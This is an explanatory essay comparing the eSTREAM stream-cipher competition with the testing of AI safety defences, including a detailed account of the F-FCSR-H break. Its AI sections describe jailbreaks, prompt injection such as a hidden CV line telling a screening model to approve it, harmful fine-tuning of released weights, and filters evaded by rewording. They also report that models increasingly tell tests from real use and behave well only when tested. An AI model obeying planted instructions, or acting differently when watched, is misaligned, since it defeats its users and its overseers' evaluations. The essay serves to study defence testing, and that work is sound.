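# Open cipher competitions as a model for testing AI safety defences

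## What are ciphers and AI safety defences, and why compare how they are tested?

An open cipher competition is a public contest in which anyone may submit an encryption algorithm and anyone may try to break the submissions. The eSTREAM project, part of an EU-funded research network called ECRYPT, ran one for stream ciphers, a class of encryption algorithms. According to Bjørstad, in *An Introduction to New Stream Cipher Designs*, the competition received 34 submissions after a call in 2004, and these were evaluated in three phases. It ended in spring 2008 with eight promising designs, but the organisers removed one that September after new attacks came out.

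Companies that build AI models also have a testing problem. They add defences against misuse and malfunction, but these defences often fail. Bengio (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that result. An attack success rate therefore means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of, such as single attempts or sets of ten.

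Cryptographers have long experience of finding out which defences withstand attack. Whether their method would work for AI safety defences depends on how closely those defences resemble ciphers, which are much simpler.

### Ciphers and the people who design them

A stream cipher stretches a short secret key into a long, random-looking string of bits called the keystream. The sender combines the keystream with the message one bit at a time using exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. XORing the result with the same keystream restores the message, so a receiver who has the key can decrypt it by generating the keystream again.

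In a toy version, the key is 1001. The keystream starts with the key, and each later bit is the XOR of the bits four and three places before it. The fifth bit is then 1 XOR 0, which is 1, and the sixth is 0 XOR 0, which is 0. The message is the letter H in ASCII.

| | |
|---|---|
| Message | 0100 1000 |
| Keystream | 1001 1010 |
| Ciphertext (message XOR keystream) | 1101 0010 |

An eavesdropper sees only the bottom row, but this cipher is still worthless for all but very short messages, for two reasons. First, a four-bit key has only sixteen possible values, so an attacker can try them all and see which one yields readable text. A longer key fixes this, since 128 bits give 2^128 possible keys, far too many for any computer to try. Second, an attacker who guesses part of the message can work out the key, even if the key is longer. In the usual code every capital letter begins with 0100 or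 0101, so an attacker can guess the first four bits of the message, XOR them with the first four bits of ciphertext and get the key, 1001. With a 128-bit key and the same type of rule, guessing 128 bits of the message would reveal the key in the same way. Real stream ciphers therefore scramble the key thoroughly before they produce any output. They mix the key with a public starting value, which lets one key serve for many messages. The result is an internal state that Bjørstad says should be at least twice the size of the key.

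A designer who did not know about the second attack would see only the 2^128 keys and feel safe. The security writer Bruce Schneier turned this into a general rule in *Schneier's Law*. Anyone can design an algorithm that they cannot break themselves, but it is a mistake to take that as evidence that nobody else can break it. Schneier quotes Charles Babbage, who had remarked in 1864 on how firmly people with a slight knowledge of deciphering believe that they can build an unbreakable cipher.

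Arithmetic partly explains why a designer's failure to break their own design proves little. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all new designs have a fatal flaw and that the designer would notice it one time in ten. A design that survives its designer's attacks then still has a 47% chance of being flawed. If outside experts would find the flaw nineteen times in twenty, a design that survives their attacks has less than a 5% chance of being flawed. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the attackers are, and a quick look by a competent outsider may not provide much. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the company broke it again in two days. Schneier adds that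 most designs that pass a first review never get another.

Such designs also reach real products. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) reports other researchers' attack on the function that authenticates messages in OSGP, a communication protocol for electricity grids. The researchers recovered the function's secret key with as few as four queries. Professionals' designs do better, though sometimes only slightly. NESSIE, an earlier European project to evaluate cryptographic algorithms, recommended no stream ciphers because cryptanalysts had successfully attacked every one submitted. Bjørstad cites this result as part of the reason for eSTREAM.

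Cryptographers decided long ago that outside attackers should be allowed to know everything about a system except the key. This follows from Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system should stay secure even when the enemy has that knowledge. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published it in 1883 as one of six rules for a good system in a survey of military cryptography. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) also gives Claude Shannon's later, shorter version, "the enemy knows the system". It is safer to rely on a secret key than a secret algorithm because a key is short and its users can change it as soon as they suspect a leak, whereas the algorithm is in every device and is hard to replace. RC4, for years the most widely used stream cipher, was a trade secret of the company RSA until someone posted it anonymously online in 1994. Within seven years researchers had found statistical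 biases in its keystream that were related to the key.

Petitcolas points out that the principle requires designers to treat a method as public while they create it, but doesn't require them to publish it. An open competition does publish the ciphers, since outsiders can hardly study a cipher they have never seen. The difference matters for AI because a company can design its filters on the assumption that attackers know them and still keep them private.

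### Defences for AI systems and the attacks on them

An AI safety defence is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or to reveal that it would do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seventeen kinds of technical safeguard, from the choice of training data to watermarks on finished images. Only some are candidates for a contest between people who build defences and people who try to break them.

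Safety training changes the model itself. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Developers also collect attacks and train the model to resist them, but this works only for weaknesses they already have examples of.

Prompt-level measures change the text a model receives without changing the model, for instance by marking which passages are material to read and which are instructions to follow. These marks are also text, and a language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C stresses that the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

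Input and output filters are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. They require extra computing. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads them can train the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests (harmful fine-tuning), and the developer cannot recall the release. Developers can try to make a model resist this tampering by keeping dangerous material out of the original training data or by suppressing the dangerous knowledge afterwards. Bengio and colleagues see promise in filtering the data, but report that researchers have struggled to make suppression robust.

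Tests for trojans and hidden goals are meant to detect these problems, not block them. A trojan is behaviour that someone has planted in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A hidden goal is one that the model pursues without showing it. Researchers look for trojans and hidden goals in a model's behaviour and, increasingly, in its internal computations, but Bengio and colleagues judge that monitors of those computations are still not robust or reliable enough.

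Developers tend to combine several of these measures so that an attack has to get past all of them. A jailbreak is an attack in which a user's input gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Jailbreaks work partly because safety training doesn't cover everything a model can do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can read rare languages and unusual encodings, but whose refusal training was mostly in plain English and a few other common languages.

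Prompt injection is text, planted in material a model reads, that makes the model act against its user's wishes. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The user, here the recruiter, is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction, classing jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks and planted text as indirect prompt injection.

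Either can be an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. For example, a filter that blocks a list of phrases known from past attacks will stop all of those attacks. But an attacker who knows about the list can reword the text, and David C warns that there are infinitely many ways to do so. Kerckhoffs's assumption applies to AI almost unchanged, since testers who know nothing about a defence can show only how it performs against equally uninformed attackers. Schneier's point applies too. Like the client with the home-made cipher, a company that tests its filter only against attacks its own staff thought of learns little about whether outsiders could defeat it.

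### Safety and security

The phrase "AI safety" covers both harm from the system's own behaviour, such as wrong medical advice to a patient who asked an honest question, and harm that an attacker causes through the system. These two problems need different tests. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) call the first safety and the second security, and explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message with a public formula. If the receiver calculates a different number, noise has damaged the message. A good 32-bit checksum misses roughly one random corruption in four billion, but it gives no protection against an attacker, who can alter the message and recalculate the checksum to match. To detect an attacker's changes, the sender needs an authentication code, which depends on a secret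 key.

Bengio and colleagues use the words differently. They count malicious misuse under safety and keep security for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Under their usage, a jailbreak would be a safety problem. The narrower usage of Lin and colleagues is more helpful for a comparison with ciphers, because a cipher exists to withstand an attacker. Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections must also withstand an attacker, who chooses the inputs and searches for the worst one.

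The cipher model does not fit bad advice to honest patients. The natural test is to sample ordinary use and count the errors, as an engineer would measure noise on the line. A prize for the cleverest attack would be a poor measure of how often patients come to harm. Hidden goals are hard to test with either approach. There is no outside attacker, and sampling may also fail. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, and a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass any number of samples.

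The comparison therefore raises two questions. The first is whether organisers could use eSTREAM's procedure to test AI defences, with an open call, several rounds of public attack and a list of surviving defences that they keep revising. The second is whether the procedure worked for ciphers only because cryptographers could state exactly what counts as a break. When an attacker produces the key, anyone can confirm the break by checking it. Villa and colleagues hold that for general-purpose AI systems neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition, and that what counts as harmless depends on the views of users and societies. If they are right, organisers could run every phase of such a competition and still be unable to agree on which defences had been broken.

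## How did eSTREAM choose ciphers, and what did it do when one was broken?

eSTREAM grew out of doubt that anyone still needed new stream ciphers. At a conference in 2004 the cryptographer Adi Shamir asked whether they were dead or alive. By then the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US standards institute NIST had chosen through an open competition, was in use almost everywhere. AES is a block cipher, meaning that it scrambles data in blocks of a fixed size, but it can also do a stream cipher's job. If a sender uses it to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the results form a keystream.

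Some cryptographers also doubted that anyone knew how to design a good stream cipher from scratch. *New Stream Cipher Designs* (Robshaw and Billet, 2008) cites NESSIE's failure to find one as some support for that view. NESSIE selected 17 algorithms of other kinds between 2000 and 2003 (Bernstein, 2024, *Cryptographic competitions*).

Shamir still thought a purpose-built stream cipher might beat AES in two areas, very fast software and very small hardware. ECRYPT held a workshop on the question in October 2004 and issued its call for ciphers the following month. These areas became the competition's two categories, called profiles.

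| | Profile 1 (software) | Profile 2 (restricted hardware) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High speed on large amounts of data | Small circuits, for example in RFID tags and sensors |
| Secret key | 128 bits | 80 bits |
| Public starting value | 64 and 128 bits | 32 and 64 bits |

The key lengths also set the intended security levels. A cipher has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about as much work as trying 2^n keys. The eSTREAM committee thought 80 bits adequate for cheap devices with modest security needs. Bernstein predicted in *Which eSTREAM ciphers have been broken?* (2008) that cryptographers would come to see 80-bit keys as "a silly historical mistake". He had entered a software cipher, Salsa20, in the competition.

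The committee judged the submissions on six criteria: security first, then performance compared with AES, performance compared with the other submissions, the designers' supporting analysis, simplicity and flexibility, and the clarity of the documents. Every cipher had to beat AES in at least one significant respect, since otherwise people could keep using AES.

### From 34 ciphers to 16

Designers submitted 34 ciphers by the deadline at the end of April 2005, about three quarters of them from outside ECRYPT. The number of candidates then fell as follows.

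| Date | Ciphers left | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | 34 | Submission and phase 1 |
| March 2006 | 27 | Phase 2 |
| March 2007 | 16 | Phase 3 |
| April 2008 | 8 | Portfolio |
| September 2008 | 7 | Revised portfolio |

Within a year, cryptanalysts had demonstrated a weakness in more than half of the submissions. In a 2007 talk, committee member Matt Robshaw concluded that new stream ciphers have a half-life of one year (Robshaw (2007), in *The eSTREAM Project*). Yet only seven ciphers left the competition at the end of phase 1, because the organisers let all designers change their ciphers, even seriously flawed ones, to avoid losing a good idea to a careless oversight. The designers of those seven either proposed no changes to address serious problems or did not send updated code and documents.

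Because the committee had been generous, a limited number of cryptanalysts had 27 ciphers to study in a year. The committee therefore named ten focus candidates that it found especially interesting and encouraged people to analyse those more. Seven were for software and four for hardware, with Phelix on both lists. Robshaw explained that the aim was to steer people away from "low hanging fruit", the weak designs that are easiest to break.

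Eight of the ten focus candidates reached phase 3, and six reached the portfolio. Of the other 17 ciphers, eight reached phase 3 and only two reached the portfolio. But the committee had picked the focus candidates because it already liked them, so these figures cannot show that the label attracted more scrutiny. Robshaw said in 2007 that the label "didn't make much difference". It also did not depend on technical merit alone, since Bernstein records in *Notes on the ECRYPT Stream Cipher project (eSTREAM)* that the committee did not give focus status to patented ciphers. That would explain why Rabbit, a fast cipher with a patent pending, was not a focus candidate, though it still reached the portfolio.

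Claims about speed also needed testing. During the AES competition, two teams had published timings for the eventual winner on Pentium processors, and one figure was four times the other. Bernstein thinks the most likely reason is that one team had written better code. For eSTREAM, Christophe De Cannière, a member of the committee, wrote a benchmarking toolkit and published it, which NESSIE had not done with its own. Designers could run it on their own computers to find where their code was slow, and outsiders could check the results. The toolkit listed each cipher at the speed of its fastest available program, so a slow early program did not count against a cipher once someone had written a faster one. It also made it easier to handle changes to ciphers. NIST had complained during the AES competition that altering a candidate would mean repeating a large amount of performance work, whereas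 eSTREAM's participants could run the toolkit again.

At the end of phase 2 the committee barred any cipher with a published attack that recovered even part of the key or internal state. It also made a first cut of the hardware ciphers, which were meant for tiny devices, by requiring each to fit into less space than AES in at least one configuration. The call had invited designers to add authentication, which lets a receiver detect changes to a message, and seven submissions did so. None of these designs remained in full by phase 3. The committee kept one of them, NLS, for encryption only, because its authentication part performed poorly.

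### Repairing ciphers during the competition

eSTREAM's participants called a change to a submission a tweak. The AES competition had allowed finalists to make minor ones. eSTREAM's call said that "potentially significant" tweaks were likely to be allowed between the first two phases, and Bernstein compares two ciphers to show how this could turn out well or badly.

Grain is a hardware cipher with an unusually small circuit. In October 2005 and January 2006, two teams published attacks on the first version. The designers changed the function that produces the output and withdrew the old version. The revised cipher, Grain v1, became a focus candidate and later joined the portfolio. If eSTREAM had rejected every cipher broken in phase 1, it would have lost one of its most popular designs.

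ABC, a software cipher, began in a similar way. Cryptanalysts broke version 1, and ABC's designers had version 2 ready by July 2005. Cryptanalysts then broke version 2 and, later, version 3. The committee dropped ABC at the end of phase 2, remarking that "the design approach appears to be flawed". Bernstein's pessimist asks why cryptanalysts should have spent scarce time on ABC when other ciphers had needed no repair.

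Organisers could not easily tell the two cases apart after the first break. A limit of one repair per cipher would have kept Grain and removed ABC a version earlier. It would also have removed Pomaranch, which reached phase 3 in its third version. Participants at eSTREAM's 2007 workshop preferred to rely on judgement, and agreed that designers of "promising" ciphers should still be allowed to tweak them.

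Robshaw called the policy "an administrative nightmare" but concluded that it had helped. In phase 2, cryptanalysts announced results against three of the 13 software ciphers and four of the 21 hardware ciphers, a much lower rate than in phase 1. Part of that improvement would have come without tweaks, because some of the weakest ciphers were already gone. Still, Bernstein's 2008 survey implies that seven of the 16 finalists were repaired ciphers, whose designers had withdrawn an earlier version after an attack. That count includes NLS, for which he finds the record unclear. Two of the seven reached the portfolio (Grain v1 and a hardware cipher called F-FCSR-H v2), compared with six of the other nine finalists.

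### The vote and the portfolio

In February 2008 eSTREAM asked people at its workshop to rate each finalist as very suitable for the portfolio (5 points), neutral (0) or not very suitable (−5), and the organisers averaged the scores. *The eSTREAM Portfolio* (Babbage, De Cannière and colleagues, 2008), published on 15 April, reports the averages and the committee's choices. The committee chose the four highest-rated ciphers in each category, software and hardware.

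| Hardware cipher | Score | Software cipher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivium | 4.35 | Rabbit | 2.80 |
| Grain v1 | 3.50 | Salsa20 | 2.80 |
| F-FCSR-H v2 | 0.52 | Sosemanuk | 1.20 |
| MICKEY v2 | 0.17 | HC-128 | 0.60 |
| Decim v2 | −1.38 | NLS v2 | −0.60 |
| Edon80 | −1.72 | LEX v2 | −1.20 |
| Pomaranch v3 | −2.24 | CryptMT v3 | −1.40 |
| Moustique | −2.50 | Dragon | −1.60 |

The committee was not bound by the vote and said it had made its own technical assessment. Its agreement with the voters offers limited reassurance because both groups relied on the same published attacks. Both also accepted F-FCSR-H, which the voters ranked above MICKEY.

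Security came first in principle, but the committee used it mainly as a threshold. It rejected Dragon, which had resisted every attack "with some margin to spare", because Dragon was slower than the other software finalists. Decim, Edon80 and Pomaranch also lost mainly on performance. The committee accepted Grain v1 even though it judged the cipher's security margin "very tight". Cryptanalysts had just found an attack on Grain v1 that was twice as fast as trying every key. The committee also recommended a version of Salsa20 that scrambles its data in 12 rounds, although the designer had recommended 20.

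The committee was not confident that people understood CryptMT's unusual design well enough, so it rejected the cipher even though nobody had found an attack on it in phase 3.

Babbage and colleagues declined to call the eight ciphers "winners" because most of the designs were very new and the committee wanted others to decide when the analysis was mature enough for standards or products. It listed the ciphers in alphabetical order, described the list as a snapshot of a fast-moving field and promised to update it. Bart Preneel, another member, added when he presented the results that eSTREAM lacked NIST's resources and aimed to promote research, whereas NIST was setting standards for decades (Preneel, in *The eSTREAM Portfolio*). A broad list promoted research better than a single choice, though it also gave the committee more chances to include a bad cipher.

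### The break of F-FCSR-H

F-FCSR-H came from a family of ciphers by the French researchers François Arnault, Thierry Berger and Cédric Lauradoux. It had already needed one repair. In July 2005 Éliane Jaulmes and Frédéric Muller published an attack on the designers' two submissions. It could recover the key of F-FCSR-8. For F-FCSR-H it gave a distinguisher, a way to tell the cipher's output from random bits better than chance. The designers admitted to "a big mistake in our design" in F-FCSR-8 and changed how F-FCSR-H mixes the key and the public starting value before it produces output. The original procedure just ran the cipher for 160 steps. The new one ran it for 20 steps, refilled its memory with the output of those steps and ran it for another 162.

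The repaired cipher, F-FCSR-H v2, went through phase 2 without focus status. In February 2008 Bernstein listed no attack on it better than trying all 2^80 keys. Two months later the committee included it partly because of "the lack of results against the cipher". For Trivium, by contrast, the committee added that the clear design had inspired many people to attack it. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, so a lack of results can mean either that many experts tried and failed or that few tried.

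Martin Hell and Thomas Johansson, of Lund University, broke the cipher that same year. They describe the attack in a conference paper, *Breaking the F-FCSR-H Stream Cipher in Real Time*, and in a longer journal version, *Breaking the Stream Ciphers F-FCSR-H and F-FCSR-16 in Real Time* (2009).

The cipher keeps its main state in a register of 160 one-bit cells. At each step the bits move one cell along, and the bit that drops out at the end, called the feedback bit, goes back into the register at many points. At 82 of these points, an adder combines it with the passing bit and a carry stored from the previous step. The adder passes on the last binary digit of the sum and stores a carry of 1 if the sum is two or three. The cipher then outputs eight bits, each the XOR of certain cells in the register.

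Only the carries make the cipher hard to solve. If it used only XOR, each output bit would give a linear equation in the unknown bits of the register, and an attacker could solve 160 of these like simultaneous equations at school. But a carry depends on products of unknown bits, and after a few steps these products appear throughout the equations. Hell and Johansson noticed that all 82 carries depend on the same feedback bit. When that bit is 0, an adder behaves as follows.

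| Passing bit | Stored carry | Bit passed on | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the feedback bit is 0, a carry of 0 stays at 0 and a carry of 1 becomes 0 about half the time, so a run of about seven 0s clears nearly all the carries. An adder whose carry is 0 just passes bits along, so the cipher is then linear until the run ends.

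Hell and Johansson first planned to wait until every carry was 0, but this never happened when they ran the cipher. The bottom row of the table shows why. During a run of zeros, the last adder has to keep passing on 0. Once its carry is 1, it can do so only if the passing bit is also 1, which makes the new carry 1 again. Hell and Johansson therefore waited for the state in which only this last carry is 1. Since they know its value, they can allow for it and the equations remain linear.

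If that state lasts for 17 steps, an attacker can write 20 bytes of output as 160 linear equations in the 160 unknown cells. The equations split into eight independent groups with 20 unknowns each, so the attacker can solve every possible case beforehand and store the answers in eight tables of about a million entries each.

The attacker does not know when the state will occur, so the attack tries each position in the keystream in turn. At each position, it looks up which register contents would fit the next 20 bytes and checks whether they predict the bytes that follow. In simulations, the right state began at about one step in 41 million (2^25.3). The cipher outputs one byte per step, so the attack would be expected to need about 41 million bytes. Hell and Johansson needed only 27 million (2^24.7) on average, because different internal states can lead to the same output and the attack sometimes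 finds an equivalent one.

They then halved the amount again. A run of ones in the feedback fills the carries just as a run of zeros clears them, and it is equally likely, so an attacker who looks for both needs 2^23.7 bytes on average. Published figures differ because of this improvement. The conference paper gives 2^24.7 for the basic attack and 2^23.7 for the improved one. The journal version gives 2^23.7 in its results and conclusion but 2^24.7 in its introduction, which seems to be left over from the basic attack. Bernstein quotes the lower figure, which is 13.6 million bytes, or 13 megabytes if a megabyte is 2^20 bytes.

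Hell and Johansson tested the improved attack on the designers' own code with 5,000 random keys. It succeeded every time, taking ten seconds on average on one desktop PC. An attacker must know the keystream, and hence the messages, for those 13 megabytes, but can then compute all the keystream that follows. They also outlined how to recover the key from the internal state, but did not program this step in full.

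The 2005 repair did not prevent this attack, because it changed only the start-up procedure and the weakness was in the register, which was the same in both versions. Anyone could have found the weakness once the designers submitted the cipher, three years before the committee selected it. Arnault, Berger and Marine Minier had come close in a paper showing that the carries cannot all stay at 0 for several steps in normal operation. This rules out Hell and Johansson's first plan but not the version with one remaining carry.

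There is little evidence that the missing focus status was to blame, since Rabbit also lacked it and has held up. Bernstein cites F-FCSR-H when he asks whether competitions give cryptanalysts enough time. His explanation is that few people are able and willing to do this work, and they have far too many ciphers to study.

The committee acted before the conference paper was published. On 8 September 2008, less than five months after the portfolio came out, *The eSTREAM Portfolio (rev. 1)* (Babbage, De Cannière and colleagues, 2008) reported on a single page that "refined analysis" had found F-FCSR-H to be flawed. The committee removed the cipher and did not replace it, which left four software and three hardware ciphers. It had never ranked the ciphers or declared them ready for use, so it could withdraw one without reopening the competition. Presumably few products contained F-FCSR-H yet.

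### Committee members who were also contestants

Hell and Johansson had a stake in the result. Both helped design Grain, which competed with F-FCSR-H in the hardware profile, and Johansson sat on the eSTREAM committee. He and nine others signed the revision that removed F-FCSR-H.

Five of the other signatories had also designed selected ciphers. Steve Babbage co-designed MICKEY, De Cannière and Preneel designed Trivium, and Anne Canteaut and Henri Gilbert were on the team that designed Sosemanuk. *eSTREAM Algorithms for the Next Round* (Robshaw and Preneel, 2007) listed Hongjun Wu, the designer of HC-128, as a member of the panel at the start of phase 3, but he did not sign the portfolio a year later. After the revision, each of the three remaining hardware ciphers had at least one designer on the committee.

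Babbage and colleagues give no rule on conflicts of interest in the portfolio report or its revision, and they do not mention any member abstaining when the committee discussed that member's cipher. In the preface to the book on the finalists, Robshaw and Billet thank the committee for its help with "very difficult and sensitive decisions" but do not explain how members dealt with their own designs.

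The conflict of interest hardly matters for the removal of F-FCSR-H, because Hell and Johansson published their method and anyone with the designers' code and a PC could check it. The selections are harder to check because they depended on judgements, such as whether Dragon was too slow or whether experts understood CryptMT well enough. Six of the ten people making those judgements had ciphers in the contest. The workshop vote offers some reassurance because it produced the same eight ciphers, although designers presumably voted too. The committee also turned down Decim, whose designers included committee members Canteaut and Gilbert.

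Banning contestants from the committee would have been damaging in so small a field, because committee members were also among the most productive attackers. Wu and Preneel published attacks on Decim, LEX, ABC, Py and Phelix. Hell and Johansson attacked Achterbahn, Pomaranch and Edon80 before they turned to F-FCSR-H. They could all still have published attacks under a ban, but only four people would have been left to make the final selection. A milder rule requiring members to leave the room when their own profile came up would have left eight people to judge the software ciphers but still only four for the hardware ciphers.

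### The seven remaining ciphers

eSTREAM reviewed the portfolio again in January 2012 and left it unchanged. Cid and Robshaw (2012), in *The eSTREAM Portfolio in 2012*, edited the review. Neither had designed a finalist, though Babbage was among the contributors. The table gives the state of attacks at that date, with the figure for Grain v1 taken from Bernstein's survey of 2008.

| Cipher | Key | Best known attacks by 2012 |
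|---|---|---|
| HC-128 | 128 bits | No significant attack |
| Rabbit | 128 bits | A distinguisher that costs more than trying every key |
| Salsa20/12 | 128 bits | None on 12 rounds; an attack on an 8-round version |
| Sosemanuk | 128 bits | About 2^136 operations, more than the 2^128 its designers claim |
| Grain v1 | 80 bits | Twice as fast as trying every key |
| MICKEY v2 | 80 bits | None on the design; simple implementations may leak secrets through timing or power use |
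| Trivium | 80 bits | None on the full cipher; key recovery if start-up runs for 767 steps instead of 1,152 |

The worst news was that Itai Dinur and Shamir had broken Grain-128, a version of Grain that had a 128-bit key and was not in the portfolio. Its designers replaced it with a new cipher called Grain-128a. In its fastest form, Grain-128a took up more space than Grain v1 and ran at half the speed.

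Nearly four years after the competition ended, Cid and Robshaw considered all seven designs sound but thought it might still be too early for most developers to use them on a large scale. Rabbit was nonetheless already part of an international standard, and an open-source encryption library for small devices included both Rabbit and HC-128. Salsa20 has kept its security margin since that review. In 2024 Bernstein still rated eight rounds of it at 128-bit security, four rounds fewer than the committee had recommended.

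## What counts as breaking a cipher?

Many attacks in eSTREAM, unlike the one on F-FCSR-H, needed more computing or data than any attacker could get. Some designers replied that such attacks broke nothing. The standard definition of security, which Bernstein uses in his survey of the competition, settles most of these disputes. A cipher is secure under this definition if nobody can tell its output from truly random bits within stated limits on time and data.

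### The distinguishing game

The definition can be explained as a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee picks a random key, runs the cipher and gives the attacker the keystream. If it lands tails, the attacker gets the same number of truly random bits. The attacker knows the cipher's design, but not the key or the result of the toss, and has to say whether the bits are keystream or random.

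An attacker who ignores the bits and guesses will be right half the time, so cryptographers measure how much better than that an attacker does. The attacker's advantage is the probability of answering "keystream" when the bits are keystream, minus the probability of answering "keystream" when the bits are random. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

The toy cipher described earlier does badly in this game. Each bit after the fourth follows from two earlier ones, so an attacker with eight bits can check the rule four times. Keystream always passes these checks, while random bits pass all four only one time in sixteen, so the attacker has an advantage of 15/16 without knowing the key.

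Real weaknesses are usually smaller, but an attacker can gain a larger advantage by examining more output. The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) describes a source of eight-bit strings whose second bit is always 0. An attacker who checks that bit has an advantage of one half with a single string and of more than 0.999999 with twenty. Another source in the lecture has no bias in any single bit or pair of bits, yet three particular bits always contain an even number of 1s. A designer therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of statistical tests, since an attacker may think of a new one. One eSTREAM submission, ZK-Crypt, failed an especially simple test. Two researchers reported that a standard compression algorithm could shrink its output, which hardly ever happens with random bits, and Bernstein confirmed the result.

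### Why a distinguisher counts as a break

A distinguisher, which tells keystream from random bits, can reveal information about a user's messages. Bernstein gives the example of a user who sends a stockbroker one encrypted message a day. The message is "BUY SHARES TODAY" on some days and random filler on all others, so that an eavesdropper can't learn anything from the timing of messages. The eavesdropper XORs each day's ciphertext with "BUY SHARES TODAY". On a buying day this cancels the message and leaves pure keystream, while on other days it leaves random bits. An eavesdropper with a distinguisher can tell which is which, and so learns when the user is buying.

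A narrower definition, under which an attacker has to find the key, would miss serious failures. Cryptanalysts found a fast way to recover the key of Hermes8F, another submission. Bernstein imagines a designer who scrambles the key with a function called MD5 and uses the result as the key for Hermes8F. The same attack would recover only the scrambled key. The attacker could then decrypt every later message, but the cipher would count as unbroken because the original key would remain secret.

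Not everyone accepted distinguishers as breaks. In *On the Applicability of Distinguishing Attacks Against Stream Ciphers*, Rose and Hawkes (2002) argued that distinguishers have nothing to do with security in practical use, and that the amount of data they require is unrelated to key length. They concluded that no cipher submitted to NESSIE could pass the project's unpublished rules on distinguishers, not even a block cipher used to encrypt a counter. Such a cipher never produces the same block twice under one key, whereas about 2^64 random 128-bit blocks would probably contain a repeat. An attacker with that much output can therefore look for repeats to tell the two apart, however long the key is.

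This is a good argument for limiting the data, but not for ignoring distinguishers that work within the limit. Bjørstad considers a distinguisher less serious than an attack that recovers the cipher's internal state, but says it still shows that the cipher has some undesirable structure and is worse than an ideal one.

### Limits on data and time

Many designers tell users to change keys after encrypting a certain amount of data. LEX, for example, allows 2^32 public starting values per key and 2^9 blocks of output for each, so an attacker can see at most 2^41 blocks from one key. An attack that needs more data than this does not work against anyone who follows these limits.

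The definition of a break must also limit the attacker's time, because an attacker with unlimited time can always win. The University of Ottawa lecture shows this with a toy generator that turns a three-bit key into four bits of output. It has eight possible keys, so it can produce at most eight of the sixteen four-bit strings. An attacker who lists those strings and answers "keystream" whenever the string is on the list has an advantage of at least one half. The same method works in principle against any cipher whose output is longer than its key, but a 128-bit key would require a list of up to 2^128 strings.

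Trying every key in this way is called brute force, and other attacks matter only if they do better. Bernstein points out that a fair comparison must include the size of the attacker's machine, since an attacker with a large budget can build many key-testing circuits and run them in parallel. Suppose that a machine costs as much as P such circuits, runs for as long as T key tests and attacks U users, each with a key of K bits. Brute force on that budget finds a key with a probability of about

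PTU / 2^K

as long as this is well below 1. A cleverer attack with the same budget has to beat that probability.

A machine the size of about a million circuits (P = 2^20) can run 2^40 key tests on each circuit in about 13 days, if each circuit tests a million keys a second. Against one user with an 80-bit key, brute force on this machine succeeds with probability 2^20 × 2^40 / 2^80 = 2^-20, or about one in a million. An attack that uses the same machine for the same time and succeeds one time in ten million is therefore worthless, however ingenious. If the attacker needs only one key from any of a million users, brute force on the same machine will find about one on average.

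Many published attacks fail this comparison because they need a lot of memory. One attack on Achterbahn, a submission with 80-bit keys, took 2^73 steps and 2^40 bits of memory. Its discoverers called it faster than brute force, but Bernstein disagreed in *Attacks*. If a key-testing circuit took up as much space as 2^12 bits of memory (an invented figure), the attacker could replace the memory with 2^28 circuits and try all 2^80 keys in the time of 2^52 tests. Even if each test took a thousand steps, this would be about two thousand times faster than the attack. Achterbahn's designers withdrew the attacked version anyway.

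### Disputes over the cost of an attack

Most attacks in eSTREAM caused no such argument. Bernstein's survey shows that the designers of at least 16 of the 34 submissions withdrew a version after an attack. The designers of a cipher called SSS wrote, "A neat attack, thanks." Mistaken attacks also tended to disappear quickly. Two researchers who had reported a bias in CryptMT's output soon admitted to "a terrible blunder". The disputes that lasted were mostly about attacks that nobody had the resources to run.

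The dispute over whether Sosemanuk had been broken was easy to resolve. The cipher accepts keys of up to 256 bits, and three cryptanalysts described an attack that takes 2^226 operations, about a billion times fewer than trying every 256-bit key. The designers replied that they had never claimed more than 128 bits of security, whatever the key length. A break has to defeat the security level the cipher's designers stated, and this attack takes 2^98 times too many operations to do that.

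Grain v1 had a much smaller margin. De Cannière, Küçük and Preneel (2008), in *Analysis of Grain's Initialization Algorithm*, found that a regularity in the cipher's start-up procedure halves the work of trying every key, leaving 79 bits of security instead of 80. Taken literally, the definition makes this a break. But Berbain, Gouget and Sibert (2008), in *Understanding Phase Shifting Equivalent Keys and Exhaustive Search*, argued that such shortcuts only speed up a brute-force search by a constant factor, so the search still takes time proportional to 2^n for an n-bit key. They had helped to design two of the other finalists, Decim and Sosemanuk, so they were not neutral.

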